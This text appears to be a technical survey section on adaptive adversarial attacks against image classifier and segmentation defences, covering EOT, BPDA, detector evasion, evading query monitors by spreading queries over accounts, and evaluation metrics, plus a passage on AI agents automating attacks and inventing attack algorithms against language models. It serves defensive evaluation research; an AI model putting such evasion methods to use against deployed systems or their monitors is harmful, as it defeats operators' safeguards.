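Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker choose a surrogate, but an attacker who can run the defence, or a copy of it, can build the whole attack around it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this to thirteen published defences, twelve for image classifiers and one for speech recognition. They got past all thirteen with techniques that were already well known, and they documented how they found each attack. Their procedure comes down to three steps, repeated until the attack stops improving:

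1. Find the component on which the defence depends. This means reading the code as well as the paper, because the two may differ, and testing what happens when parts of the defence are missing.
2. Put that component inside the objective that the attack maximises.
3. Confirm that the objective tracks success, so that a higher value really means a more successful attack.

The third step is easy to overlook. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 5 and two wrong classes 2 and 1, and the attack maximises the highest wrong score. The attack might change the scores to 9, 6 and 5, which triples the objective from 2 to 6 but leaves the label the same. Maximising the highest wrong score minus the correct score avoids this, since that difference is −3 both before and after the change. The developers of one of the thirteen defences had used the flawed objective in their own adaptive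 attack.

Plain cross-entropy fails the same test on a segmentation model, so an attack that uses it can be weak even if it handles the defence perfectly. An evaluator can check for this problem by recording the objective and the number of wrong pixels at every step to see whether they rise together.

### Averaging over a random defence

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with a random defence by averaging the gradient over many draws. For a random transformation $t$,

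$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathcal{L}(f(t(x)),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(t(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are independent draws. Arnab and colleagues used this method against random JPEG compression. If the transformation moves pixels, as cropping and rescaling do, an attacker on a segmentation model has to move the labels in $y$ to match, or the loss will compare the wrong pixels.

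If the gradient at one pixel is 3 for half of the draws and −1 for the other half, the mean is 1, so the attacker should raise the pixel's value. A single draw gives the wrong sign half the time, but the average of 40 draws is positive about 99.9% of the time.

The attacker has to average gradients, not finished perturbations. If many PGD runs each used one fixed draw, half would raise the pixel by the full budget and half would lower it, so the average perturbation would be close to zero. The Mixup Inference paper, whose defence blends the input with randomly chosen images, made a similar mistake by averaging several adversarial images, each from a weak attack, and reported an accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD through the blending step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same model without the defence.

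### Replacing a step that has no gradient

Some defences include a step $g$, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real $g$ when computing the model's output but replaces it with a smooth approximation $\hat g$ when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(g(x)),y) \approx J_{\hat g}(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z \mathcal{L}(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

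Here $J_{\hat g}$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\hat g$. A cleaning step should return an image close to the original, so the attacker can often use $\hat g(x)=x$, which removes the matrix from the formula. The attacker then cleans the image, computes the gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one.

BPDA defeats the earlier defence that rounds pixel values to the nearest ten, where PGD could not move a pixel from 101. It treats the derivative of the rounding as 1, so the derivative of the score $107 - v$ is −1 and the attack raises the pixel. With steps of 2, the pixel reaches 103, which is still rounded to 100, and then 105, which is rounded to 110 and flips the label.

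The real step has to stay in the forward pass. If the score were $103 - v$, an attacker who left the rounding out of both passes would count 104 as a success, although the defended model would still receive 100. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

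BPDA can fail if the approximation is poor. Many defences are also random as well as non-differentiable. ME-Net, a classifier defence, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its developers attacked it with BPDA but did not average over the random deletions, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack was 35%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at each step, which lowered the accuracy to 15%.

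Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variable for attacking defences that clean an image through a long loop of computations. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the cleaning step $g$ leaves unchanged, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker then searches over $z$ without computing a gradient through the loop.

### Getting past a detector

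Against a detector, the attacker has to fool two systems with one perturbation. If $d(x)$ is the detector's score and it rejects anything above $\tau$, a natural objective is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ d(x+\delta)-\tau\big)$$

The penalty disappears once the score falls below the threshold, so the attack uses none of its budget to lower the score further. The constant $\lambda$ balances evading the detector against changing the labels. If it is too small, the detector catches the image, and if it is too large, the labels stay correct, so attackers usually have to try several values.

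An attack can avoid the balancing by pursuing one goal at a time. Tramèr and colleagues did this against a defence with a separate detector for each class. For a chosen wrong class $t$, let $m_t$ be the lead of that class over all others in the classifier and $h_t$ the score of its detector, which accepts the image if $h_t$ is high enough. They maximised

$$J_t(x') = \begin{cases} m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x') < \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

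with a small margin $\kappa$, so that the attack first secured the wrong label and then worked on the detector. They ran it for every wrong class and kept the best result. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, accuracy fell from 30% under the developers' attack to 11%. Trying every target is impossible on a segmentation model, because each pixel has its own label, but an evaluator could try a handful of target maps.

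Another approach is to copy a clean image's internal values. "The Odds are Odd" is a detector that adds noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores shift. Ordinary PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident, and attacks that look for the smallest perturbation leave the image abnormally close to a decision boundary. The detector can spot both. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

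$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where $z$ is the vector of class scores. The result has roughly the confidence of an ordinary image. The developers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. The matching attack always fooled the classifier and lowered detection to 17%, and averaging the same objective over the noise lowered it to 0%. The developers had also tried EOT, but with the ordinary PGD objective, which still produced overconfident predictions.

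### What went wrong in thirteen evaluations

The developers of nearly all thirteen defences had tried their own adaptive attack. The table gives the accuracy of six of the defences on CIFAR-10 before and after Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack. The budget was about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

| Defence | Earlier attack | Improved attack | Main change |
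|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged gradients over 20,000 noisy copies per step |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Removed numerically unstable functions and changed the loss |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Used larger and more numerous steps, then a second kind of attack |
| Max-Mahalanobis training | 24% | under 0.5% | Attacked the distances that the classifier compares |
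| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Averaged 40 gradients per step |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Ran PGD through the blending step |

Tripling the attack's step size reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. Removing the last few percentage points required a different method, which started from a badly distorted image and moved along the decision boundary towards the clean image.

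Complicated defences often depended on one simple part. A generative classifier combined three networks and four scoring terms, but only one term differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5%. The classifier was also so random that it mislabelled clean images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could get a wrong label by submitting the same image repeatedly.

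Complicated attacks, however, tended to fail. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" describes a detector that checks whether a prediction survives random noise and whether a gradient attack can change it within a few steps. Its developers tested it with an attack whose objective added four terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confident adversarial image with PGD and moved it back towards the original by binary search. If the image failed the noise check, they moved it away from the decision boundary, and if it was too hard to change, they moved it closer. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

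Combining a new defence with adversarial training sometimes reduced robustness. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy, while the same architecture with adversarial training alone kept over 40%, probably because the attack used during training was too weak to find ME-Net's worst cases. Segmentation defences could have the same problem if their developers train and test them with the same short attack.

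Tramèr and colleagues recommend against reusing their attacks as templates, because someone can always design a weak defence that stops a particular attack. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded on two that the hand-made attacks broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues also treat their own advice as provisional. One defence took a majority vote among three networks, and PGD on the average of the networks' probabilities reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, even though the average does not exactly track the vote.

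None of this proves that an attack is the best possible. For the class-by-class detectors, which kept some accuracy, Tramèr and colleagues judged the attack close to its limit because doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point.

### Cleaning the image before segmentation

Random JPEG compression has had the clearest adaptive test of any cleaning step for segmentation. Arnab and colleagues removed nearly all of its apparent benefit. Other methods have had weaker tests. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, list image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of other images, and non-local means, which averages similar patches. They also list a denoising autoencoder and a defence against attacks confined to a patch, which masks parts of the image and fills them in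 again. They say that developers designed and tested these defences against specific types of attack, and that the defences might do badly against new ones. Croce and colleagues criticise an autoencoder and a Wiener filter on similar grounds.

Most of these steps should be easy to include in an attack. An autoencoder is a neural network, and a Wiener filter computes its output from the averages and variances of neighbouring pixels, so standard software can differentiate through both. Including them may remove the protection, as it did for a classifier defence called the robust sparse Fourier transform, which keeps only an image's largest frequency components. Its developers tested it with adversarial images made for the undefended classifier. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in an existing attack that changes as few pixels as possible, the attack needed to change a median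 of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

Quilting chooses patches, a step that has no gradient, so an attack on it would probably need BPDA with the identity as the approximation. Such defences have performed poorly on classifiers. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one defence that used a non-differentiable input transformation to 0% on ImageNet.

Diffusion purification is harder to attack. It adds noise to the image and then removes it in many small steps with a generative model, so its output is random and its gradient takes a very long computation. An attacker needs EOT to handle the randomness and a method such as BPDA to avoid computing the full gradient. A limited literature search found no adaptive test of diffusion purification on a segmentation model. An evaluator who runs one should start with fixed noise and few denoising steps, because an attack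 that fails even in that easier setting is probably faulty.

### Checking whether overlapping patches agree

*Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detector that uses the dependence of a pixel's label on its surroundings, a property of segmentation that classifiers lack. The detector crops two overlapping patches from an image, segments each separately and compares the labels where they overlap. The labels mostly agree on a clean image but tend to differ on an attacked one, because cropping weakens the perturbation.

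The patches are 512 pixels square and offset by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction, so they share at least three quarters of their area. The detector measures the mIoU between the two segmentations of the overlap, averages it over $K$ random pairs of patches and rejects the image if the average is too low.

Xiao and colleagues tested the detector on Cityscapes, using two attacks, DAG and Houdini, to try to replace the whole label map with a picture of Hello Kitty or a single colour. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. With one pair of patches, the AUC was 92–97% against Houdini, and with five or more pairs it was about 100% against both attacks.

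They then ran adaptive attacks on this detector and on a simpler one, which blurs the image and checks whether the label map changes. For the blur detector, they added the blur to the network as an extra layer and attacked the two together. On one network, the AUC against Houdini with the Hello Kitty target fell to 78% for a slight blur and to 0% for two stronger ones. An AUC of 0% means that blurring changed the label maps of the attacked images less than those of the clean images.

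The adaptive attack on the patch detector pushed the whole image and $K$ random patches towards the target map at the same time. The detector's AUC stayed at nearly 100%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible patches for an attacker to cover.

This is the best adaptive result for any segmentation detector described here, but the lessons from the thirteen defences suggest several ways to improve the attack. Its objective is stricter than necessary, because it forces every patch to match a chosen map, when evading the detector only requires the patches to agree with each other. An attacker could first make the labels wrong and then maximise the agreement between patches. Drawing new patches at every step and averaging the gradients over them would also prevent the attack from fitting one particular set. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker could submit a clean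 photograph of another street. An unlimited attack should therefore always succeed eventually, and if the detector still caught nearly everything, the attack would be at fault.

The choice of targets also matters. Maag and colleagues point out that Xiao and colleagues tested the detector only on images altered to produce a specific map. An attack that erases one pedestrian would leave most of the overlap unchanged. As printed, the formula averages only over classes that appear in both versions of the overlap, so it would leave out the pedestrian class if it appeared in only one. The only effect would be a slightly lower IoU for whatever replaced the pedestrian, usually road. An evaluator should test such attacks before relying on the detector in traffic.

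### Checking the model's uncertainty

Running the network on many patches is slow. Maag and colleagues use a single run and look at how uncertain the model is at each pixel. Their main measure is the entropy of the class probabilities $p_k$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$E = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

With two classes, a pixel given a 50% probability of belonging to one class has an entropy of 1, and a pixel given 99% has an entropy of 0.08. The tested attacks tended to raise entropy in the regions where they succeeded. The detector averages the entropy, two related measures and the probability of each class over the image. On Cityscapes this gives 22 numbers, which go to a simple classifier. A variant feeds the full map of entropies to a small neural network.

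The first version of the method, in *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), reached average detection accuracies of up to 100%. The 2024 study covers more attacks and newer networks and reports an average of 89.36%. Its attacks include FGSM, PGD, DAG and two that remove pedestrians from the label map. All of them are oblivious attacks, in the sense used earlier, because none is designed to evade the detector. Maag and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the segmentation model but not the detector.

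Keeping the detector private may not help much, because an attacker can use the matching attack without knowing anything about it. Let $x^*$ be a clean photograph of a different street. The attacker minimises the difference between the two sets of output probabilities, summed over pixels $a$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{a} \big\|p(x+\delta)_a - p(x^*)_a\big\|_2^2$$

If the match were perfect, all 22 numbers and the full entropy map would be the same as those of a clean image, and no detector that uses only the model's output could tell the difference. Whether an attack can get close enough within a small budget is an open question. Targeted attacks with a budget of 2/255 can make an undefended model produce a false segmentation map, but matching the probabilities is harder than matching the labels. An attacker could also pursue the weaker goal of lowering the mean entropy, which is differentiable,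 by adding it to the loss as a penalty.

A defender can also compare the label map with the output of a second task, such as depth estimation. If the label map shows empty road where the depth map shows an obstacle, at least one of them is wrong. To avoid detection, the attacker has to change both outputs consistently, and can attempt this by including both networks in the attack's objective. Maag and colleagues mention joint training with depth estimation, but as a way to make the segmentation model itself more robust, and they include it among the defences tested only against specific attacks.

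### Robust SAM

In *Robust SAM*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) defend the Segment Anything Model by retraining a tiny part of it. They write the weights of each convolutional layer at the end of the image encoder as a product of three matrices, $W = UPV^{\top}$. The matrix $P$ is diagonal, and its entries (the singular values) set the strength of the patterns described by $U$ and $V$. They train only these entries, 512 in all out of about 94 million parameters, on adversarial versions of Pascal VOC photographs.

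They test the model with three attacks at 16/255, including one of their own that disrupts features important for both clicks and boxes. The table gives the mIoU of the original and defended models under that attack, and on clean images when the user draws a box.

| Dataset | Original, attacked | Defended, attacked | Original, clean | Defended, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 6.4% | 35.0% | 87.1% | 80.9% |
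| MS-COCO | 5.9% | 29.6% | 78.8% | 64.2% |
| SA-1B | 8.1% | 36.0% | 94.0% | 74.0% |

Long and colleagues define the task as recovering the correct masks for a fixed set of adversarial images, apparently computed on the original SAM. They report no attack designed against the defended model. The test therefore measures how well perturbations made for SAM transfer to a slightly altered copy of it. Even under these transferred perturbations, the defended model loses more than half its clean mIoU on Pascal VOC.

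An adaptive test would be simple here. The defence adds no randomness and no non-differentiable step, so an attacker with the new weights can run the same attack on the defended model and choose the important features again. Until someone reports the result of such a test, the gains in the table are best read as resistance to old adversarial images.

### Watching for suspicious queries

A defender can also detect attacks that query the model repeatedly. A monitor can store a compact fingerprint of each image a customer submits and raise an alarm when too many are nearly identical. The service can then block the account or return misleading answers. This defence does not change the model itself, so it does not protect against an attacker who has the weights.

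The segmentation attacks described earlier would stand out to such a monitor. Near the end of a 50-query run, DLA flips one narrow band of the image at a time, so two successive queries differ in at most a sixteenth of their pixels. CR-PBGD submits tens of thousands of images that all lie within the perturbation budget of the same photograph. But a fixed camera above a quiet street also sends nearly the same picture repeatedly, so a strict monitor could block honest customers.

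The attacker can adapt by taking larger steps, so that successive queries look less alike, or by cropping and shifting the image between queries. Spreading the queries over several accounts works if the monitor treats each account separately. These changes make the search less efficient, so a test should record how many queries the adapted attack needs as well as whether it succeeds. A transfer attack avoids the problem almost entirely because it may need only one query, and the attack by Cai and colleagues needs at most 20.

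The results for PBGD, DLA and SegPAR all come from models that answered every query. They don't show how well the attacks would work against a monitored service, or how much a monitor would protect a segmentation model from an attacker who expected it.

### Agents that write adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no tool could automate adaptive attacks, but AI agents can now carry out some of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on breaking image classifier defences. The best group of agents together broke 87% of the versions written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in real research code. The best single model named, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%. An earlier version by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counts a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half the clean figure. In that version, Claude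 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of 51 real implementations running in a usable form, made 22 differentiable and broke 11 with PGD. When a defence had misleading gradients, it never found the right fix. These models date from 2025, so their scores probably understate what current agents can do. In work on language models, *Claudini* describes agents that invented attack algorithms stronger than existing ones, while *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that human experts still routinely succeeded where automated attacks had failed.

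## Measuring the damage an attack does

Whether an attack on a label map looks harmless or severe depends on which pixels, classes and images the evaluator counts.

### One attack, five scores

Suppose an image has 9,500 road pixels and 500 person pixels, and the model labels all of them correctly. An attack then makes the model label every person pixel as road. Pixel accuracy falls only to 95%, but the mIoU falls to 47.5%, because the IoU is 9,500/10,000 = 95% for road and 0% for person. An evaluator who counts an attack as successful only when at least 50% of the pixels are wrong would record this attack as a failure, even though the model no longer labels any of the person's pixels correctly.

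Another attack on the same image might leave the person's labels unchanged but cause 5,000 road pixels to be labeled as sky. The table shows scores for both attacks, with mIoU averaged over the road and person classes.

| Criterion | Person becomes road | 5,000 road pixels become sky |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy left | 95% | 50% |
| mIoU left | 47.5% | 73.7% |
| Share of pixels changed | 5% | 50% |
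| Past a 50% damage threshold | no | yes |
| Share of person pixels labelled road | 100% | 0% |

Pixel accuracy makes the sky attack look much worse, and mIoU makes erasing the person look worse.

The natural score for a targeted attack is the share of target pixels that the model labels with the attacker's class, which Cai and colleagues call the pixel success ratio. It doesn't count changes in the rest of the map, so it can't distinguish an attack that only removes one person from an attack that also corrupts the rest of the scene. It also isn't comparable with their success rate for object detectors, which is the share of images where the detector finds the attacker's class in the chosen region with an IoU above 0.3. Their joint attack scored 60–70% on both kinds of model, but this doesn't mean it was equally effective on both.

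A damage threshold classes the attack on each image as a success or a failure, which is convenient but discards information about how much damage it did. ALMAProx aims to make the model misclassify 99% of an image's pixels. Croce and colleagues used the same threshold on 160 Pascal VOC images and counted a model as robust on an image if the attack fell short. On a PIR-AT model at 32/255, their masked cross-entropy attack succeeded on every image, while ALMAProx failed on 77%. But if an attack made a model misclassify 98% of the pixels in every image, this criterion would still rate the model as perfectly robust. An evaluator who uses a threshold should therefore report results at several thresholds or plot the whole distribution of damage.

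Some papers also report mean class accuracy, the share of each class's pixels that the model gets right, averaged over classes. Pascal VOC used it as the official score in 2007 but switched to mIoU a year later because mean class accuracy doesn't penalise false positives, according to *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023). The two scores can differ widely under attack. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* lists results for an adversarially trained PSPNet after ten steps of three attacks. CosPGD left an mIoU of 17.1% and a mean class accuracy of 38.8%. SegPGD and an iterated form of FGSM left nearly the same mIoU, 20.6% and 20.7%, but their mean class accuracies differed by three points. SEA's balanced loss lowers mean class accuracy because it is an upper bound on mIoU, but these figures show that the bound can be loose.

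### The clean score

*FSPGD* reports the mIoU before and after each attack and discusses the difference. The difference alone can mislead, because a model that scores poorly before the attack has few points to lose. In tests by Halmosi and colleagues on Pascal VOC, a PSPNet trained only on PGD images lost 19 points, falling from 24.3% to 5.4%. The smaller PIR-AT model lost 39 points, falling from 72.1% to 32.8%, but it started much higher and kept a larger share of its score.

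The clean and attacked scores should also come from the same procedure. Halmosi and colleagues found that the original evaluators of DDC-AT and SegPGD training averaged the model's predictions for each image and its mirrored copy, but only for clean images, which raises the clean score considerably. The evaluators also cut each image into overlapping tiles, attacked the tiles separately and averaged the predictions where they overlapped. Croce and colleagues instead resized each image to 512 × 512 pixels and attacked a central crop. Because of such differences, scores from separate papers are only roughly comparable, even with the same model and perturbation budget.

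### Pooled or averaged over images

The usual mIoU adds up each class's pixels over the whole test set before dividing. For $K$ classes and $N$ images,

$$\text{pooled mIoU}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{n}TP_{cn}}{\sum_{n}(TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn})}$$

The alternative is to compute an mIoU for each image and average the results. If $S_n$ is the set of classes that count in image $n$,

$$\text{image-averaged mIoU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|S_n|}\sum_{c\in S_n}\frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}$$

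Suppose one photograph contains a car of 9,000 pixels and another a car of 100 pixels, and an attack erases only the small car. The pooled IoU for cars is 9,000/9,100, or 98.9%. The average of the two images' IoUs is 50%.

Real datasets contain differences of this size. Wang and colleagues show a car in Cityscapes whose side mirror covers about 2,000 pixels, twice as many as an entire distant car. In Mapillary Vistas, another street dataset, one car's front wheel covers about 600,000 pixels and a whole car elsewhere covers about 1,000.

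The order of averaging also matters. Suppose road appears in ten images with an IoU of 90% in each, and a person appears in only one of them, with an IoU of 0%. Averaging within each image and then over images gives 85.5%, while averaging each class over its own images and then over classes gives 45%. Wang and colleagues point out that averaging within images first favours classes that appear in many images, though it also gives every image its own score, so an evaluator can draw a histogram and look at the worst cases.

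Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks on up to 12 datasets and found only minor changes in rank between the pooled and averaged scores on clean images. On one dataset, Pascal Context, every network scored 0% on its worst 1% of images for each class, even without an attack. A worst-case score after an attack is therefore hard to interpret without the same score from before it.

Image-averaged mIoU also needs a rule for classes absent from an image. Wang and colleagues leave out any class missing from the true map, even if the model predicts it somewhere. Another option is to count every class that appears in either map, so a stray patch of an absent class scores zero. Suppose the attack that erased the person also scattered a few pixels of three absent classes over the road. The image's mIoU stays at about 47.5% under Wang and colleagues' rule but drops to about 95/5 = 19% under the other.

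### Large objects survive and small ones vanish

Halmosi and colleagues computed both kinds of mIoU after their ten attacks and concluded that PIR-AT models trade protection of small objects for protection of large ones. The table compares the smaller PIR-AT model with a PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images, both on Pascal VOC at 8/255.

| Score | PIR-AT | PSPNet, SegPGD images only |
|---|---|---|
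| Pixel accuracy | 92.8% → 71.8% | 79.1% → 46.2% |
| Pooled mIoU | 72.1% → 32.8% | 23.3% → 5.9% |
| Image-averaged mIoU | 74.1% → 13.2% | 36.1% → 13.3% |

After the attacks, PIR-AT is far ahead on pixel accuracy and pooled mIoU, but the two models are level on image-averaged mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the attacks erase small objects from many images, which barely affects the pooled score. Their example maps fit this explanation. In the maps for two photographs of birds, the small birds disappear completely, while much of the large one remains, especially with PIR-AT.

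However, lost objects alone can hardly explain such a large fall in image-averaged mIoU. PDPGD, one of the weakest of the ten attacks on this model, lowered its pixel accuracy by only 0.4 points and its pooled mIoU by 3, yet the image-averaged mIoU fell from 74.1% to 20.0%. In the road example, erasing the only person still left an mIoU of 47.5%, and most Pascal VOC images contain only a few objects. Much of the fall could come from stray patches labelled as classes that are absent from the image, if each such class counts as zero. The formula that Halmosi and colleagues give does not specify how to treat absent classes, so the 13.2% is weaker evidence of size bias than it looks.

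A more direct test would score objects individually, as Wang and colleagues do for datasets that outline each object separately. They count each object's correct and missed pixels exactly and divide the false positives among the objects of that class in proportion to their size. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) proposes a similar score that splits the prediction into objects. An evaluator could group such scores by object size and compare them before and after the attack. Without object outlines, the class-first average over images is a reasonable substitute, since Wang and colleagues found that it was usually very close to their object-level score.

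### Background pixels

Croce and colleagues count background pixels, while Halmosi and colleagues report results both with and without them. After the ten attacks on the smaller PIR-AT model, leaving out the background lowers pixel accuracy from 71.8% to 53.0% but raises pooled mIoU from 32.8% to 43.1%.

Excluding background pixels lowers accuracy because they are easier to classify correctly. It raises mIoU because it removes false positives, such as empty background that an attack makes the model label as a person. A score without background therefore misses most objects that the model falsely detects.

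On ADE20K, "background" means pixels outside the 150 benchmark classes, which most evaluations ignore. Croce and colleagues trained one ordinary model with these pixels as an extra class and another without them. The extra class barely affected performance on the 150 standard classes, where both models had an mIoU of 43.8% and pixel accuracy was 80.2% with the extra class and 80.4% without it. Counting the extra class in the evaluation lowered the first model's scores to 75.5% accuracy and 41.1% mIoU. Two papers may therefore report clean accuracies of 75.5% and 80.2% for the same model because only one of them counts background pixels.

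The safest procedure is to let the attack target every pixel and to report scores both with and without the background. If the attack ignores background pixels, a good score on them is weak evidence of robustness.

### True labels or the model's own prediction

An evaluator can compare the model's prediction on the attacked image with the true labels or, as *SegPAR* does during its attack, with the model's prediction on the clean image. The two comparisons can give different estimates of the damage from the same attack.

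Suppose a model classifies 8,000 of 10,000 pixels correctly. An attack makes 2,500 of those wrong, corrects 200 that were wrong, and moves 300 from one wrong class to another. The attack changes 30% of the predicted labels but lowers pixel accuracy by only 23 points, from 80% to 57%.

The share of changed labels measures how much the attacker can change the output and requires no annotation, but it is a poor basis for comparing models. A model that labels everything background never changes its output, so it would look perfectly robust. Scoring it against the true labels shows that it segments poorly, at least when the metric is mIoU.

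Scores based on true labels have the opposite weakness, because they include mistakes that the model made before the attack. Studies of classifiers can avoid this by attacking only images that the model labels correctly. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, for instance, starts from 1,000 such images, so existing errors do not inflate the success rate. Almost no segmentation map is entirely correct, so the nearest equivalent is to count only the pixels that were correct before the attack. In the example, the attack flipped 2,500 of the 8,000 such pixels, or 31%.

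### Keeping the worst of several attacks

Different attacks work best on different images, so an evaluator should combine them. This is simple for pixel accuracy, where the evaluator can run every attack on every image and keep the lowest accuracy for each. Each image contributes separately to the average, so keeping the lowest value for each image gives the lowest average.

This method can fail for pooled mIoU. Suppose a test set has two images, one with 9,900 road pixels and 100 person pixels, and the other with 5,000 of each. The attacks have no effect on the evenly split image. On the other image, attack A turns the person into road and attack B turns 4,000 road pixels into sky. With mIoU averaged over road and person, the results are:

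| Attack used | mIoU of the attacked image | Pooled mIoU of both images |
|---|---|---|
| A: person becomes road | 49.5% | 98.7% |
| B: 4,000 road pixels become sky | 79.8% | 86.6% |

Attack A damages the image more, but attack B lowers the pooled score more, because the other image contains so many correctly labelled person pixels that losing 100 barely changes that score.

Checking every combination is out of the question. With three attacks and the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC, there are about $10^{691}$ of them. SEA therefore uses a greedy search:

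1. Find the single attack that gives the lowest pooled mIoU and select it for every image.
2. Go through the images in random order. For each one, check whether switching to another attack would lower the pooled mIoU, and switch if it would.
3. Repeat with a new random order until a whole round brings no improvement.

Croce and colleagues found that 5–10 rounds of the search are usually enough. The search takes little compute because it needs only the true positives, false positives and false negatives for each class, image and attack. It may miss the worst combination, but its result is never weaker than the best single attack.

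Halmosi and colleagues choose the attack with the lowest mIoU on each image, even when they report pooled mIoU. This does not guarantee the lowest pooled mIoU. On Pascal VOC, their combination of all ten attacks left the PSPNet trained only on PGD images with a pooled mIoU of 5.37%, slightly higher than the 5.34% left by one attack from SEA alone.

Combining attacks can matter much more than this. On the PIR-AT model that Croce and colleagues tested at 8/255, the best single attack reduced mIoU to 38.4%, while the combined attack, SEA, reduced it to 34.6%. Combining only the Jensen-Shannon and balanced attacks gave 34.7%, so an evaluator who only needs mIoU could skip the third run on that model. SEA's lowest accuracy and lowest mIoU come from different selections of attacks, so there may be no single set of attacked images that produces both scores.

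### Counting queries

The damage a black-box attack does means little without the number of queries it used. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* evaluates attacks by success rate, number of queries and perturbation size together. The paper also notes that Google charged $1.50 for 1,000 image queries in 2019. At that price, attacking one image would cost about $56 with CR-PBGD, which uses 37,500 queries, and less than 8 cents with DLA, which uses 50.

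A curve of damage against the number of queries shows the result most clearly. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, plots the success rate of score-based attacks this way. For label-only attacks, it plots the remaining distance to the clean image. For segmentation attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, an evaluator can plot pixel accuracy or mIoU instead. Cai and colleagues plot mIoU, and their curves drop most in the first three or four queries and then flatten towards 20.

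A single average can rank attacks in the wrong order. Suppose attacks A and B each get up to 1,000 queries on each of 100 images. Attack A succeeds on 50 images after 100 queries each and fails on the rest. Attack B succeeds on the same 50 just as quickly, and on 40 more after 600 queries each. Attack B is better, but its successes take 322 queries on average, compared with 100 for A. Counting each failure as 1,000 queries gives the right order, with 390 for B and 550 for A, but these averages depend on the query limit. If the limit were 10,000 and neither attack succeeded on any more images, they would be 1,290 and 5,050. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids the problem. Both attacks have succeeded on 50% of images after 100 queries, and B reaches 90% after 600.

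Averages are also uninformative when nearly every run approaches the limit. In *SegPAR*'s tests on Cityscapes models without adversarial training, all four attacks average between 919 and 998 queries to find the final image, with a limit of 1,000. Many of these runs were probably still finding better images when their queries ran out, so the scores depend on the limit as much as on the attacks.

Restarts also count toward the query total, so an evaluator who runs an attack five times with 200 queries each and keeps the worst result has used 1,000 queries. Chen and colleagues instead average three runs, which shows what a typical run achieves.

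### Queries and gradient steps

*SegPAR* counts one query as one gradient step, so black-box and white-box attacks get the same number of updates. But a gradient step takes more computation, because it needs a backward pass as well as the single forward pass that a query needs. It also provides more information, since it gives the full gradient, which ZOO would need millions of queries to match on a street scene.

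Counting one gradient as one query makes more sense as a deliberately extreme assumption. *Blacklight* (2020), which presents a defence that detects query attacks on classifiers, assumes an attacker who gets a perfect gradient from each query. PGD then needs only 3.1 queries on average and the Carlini-Wagner attack 6.3. Blacklight detected 81% of these hypothetical PGD attacks and all of the Carlini-Wagner ones. The assumption favours the attacker here, so it makes the test of the defence harder. It does not make the white-box attacks in *SegPAR*'s comparison stronger. To compare white-box and black-box attacks, an evaluator should run each until its own curve flattens and report queries and computing time separately.

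## Measuring success when the attacker knows or does not know the defence

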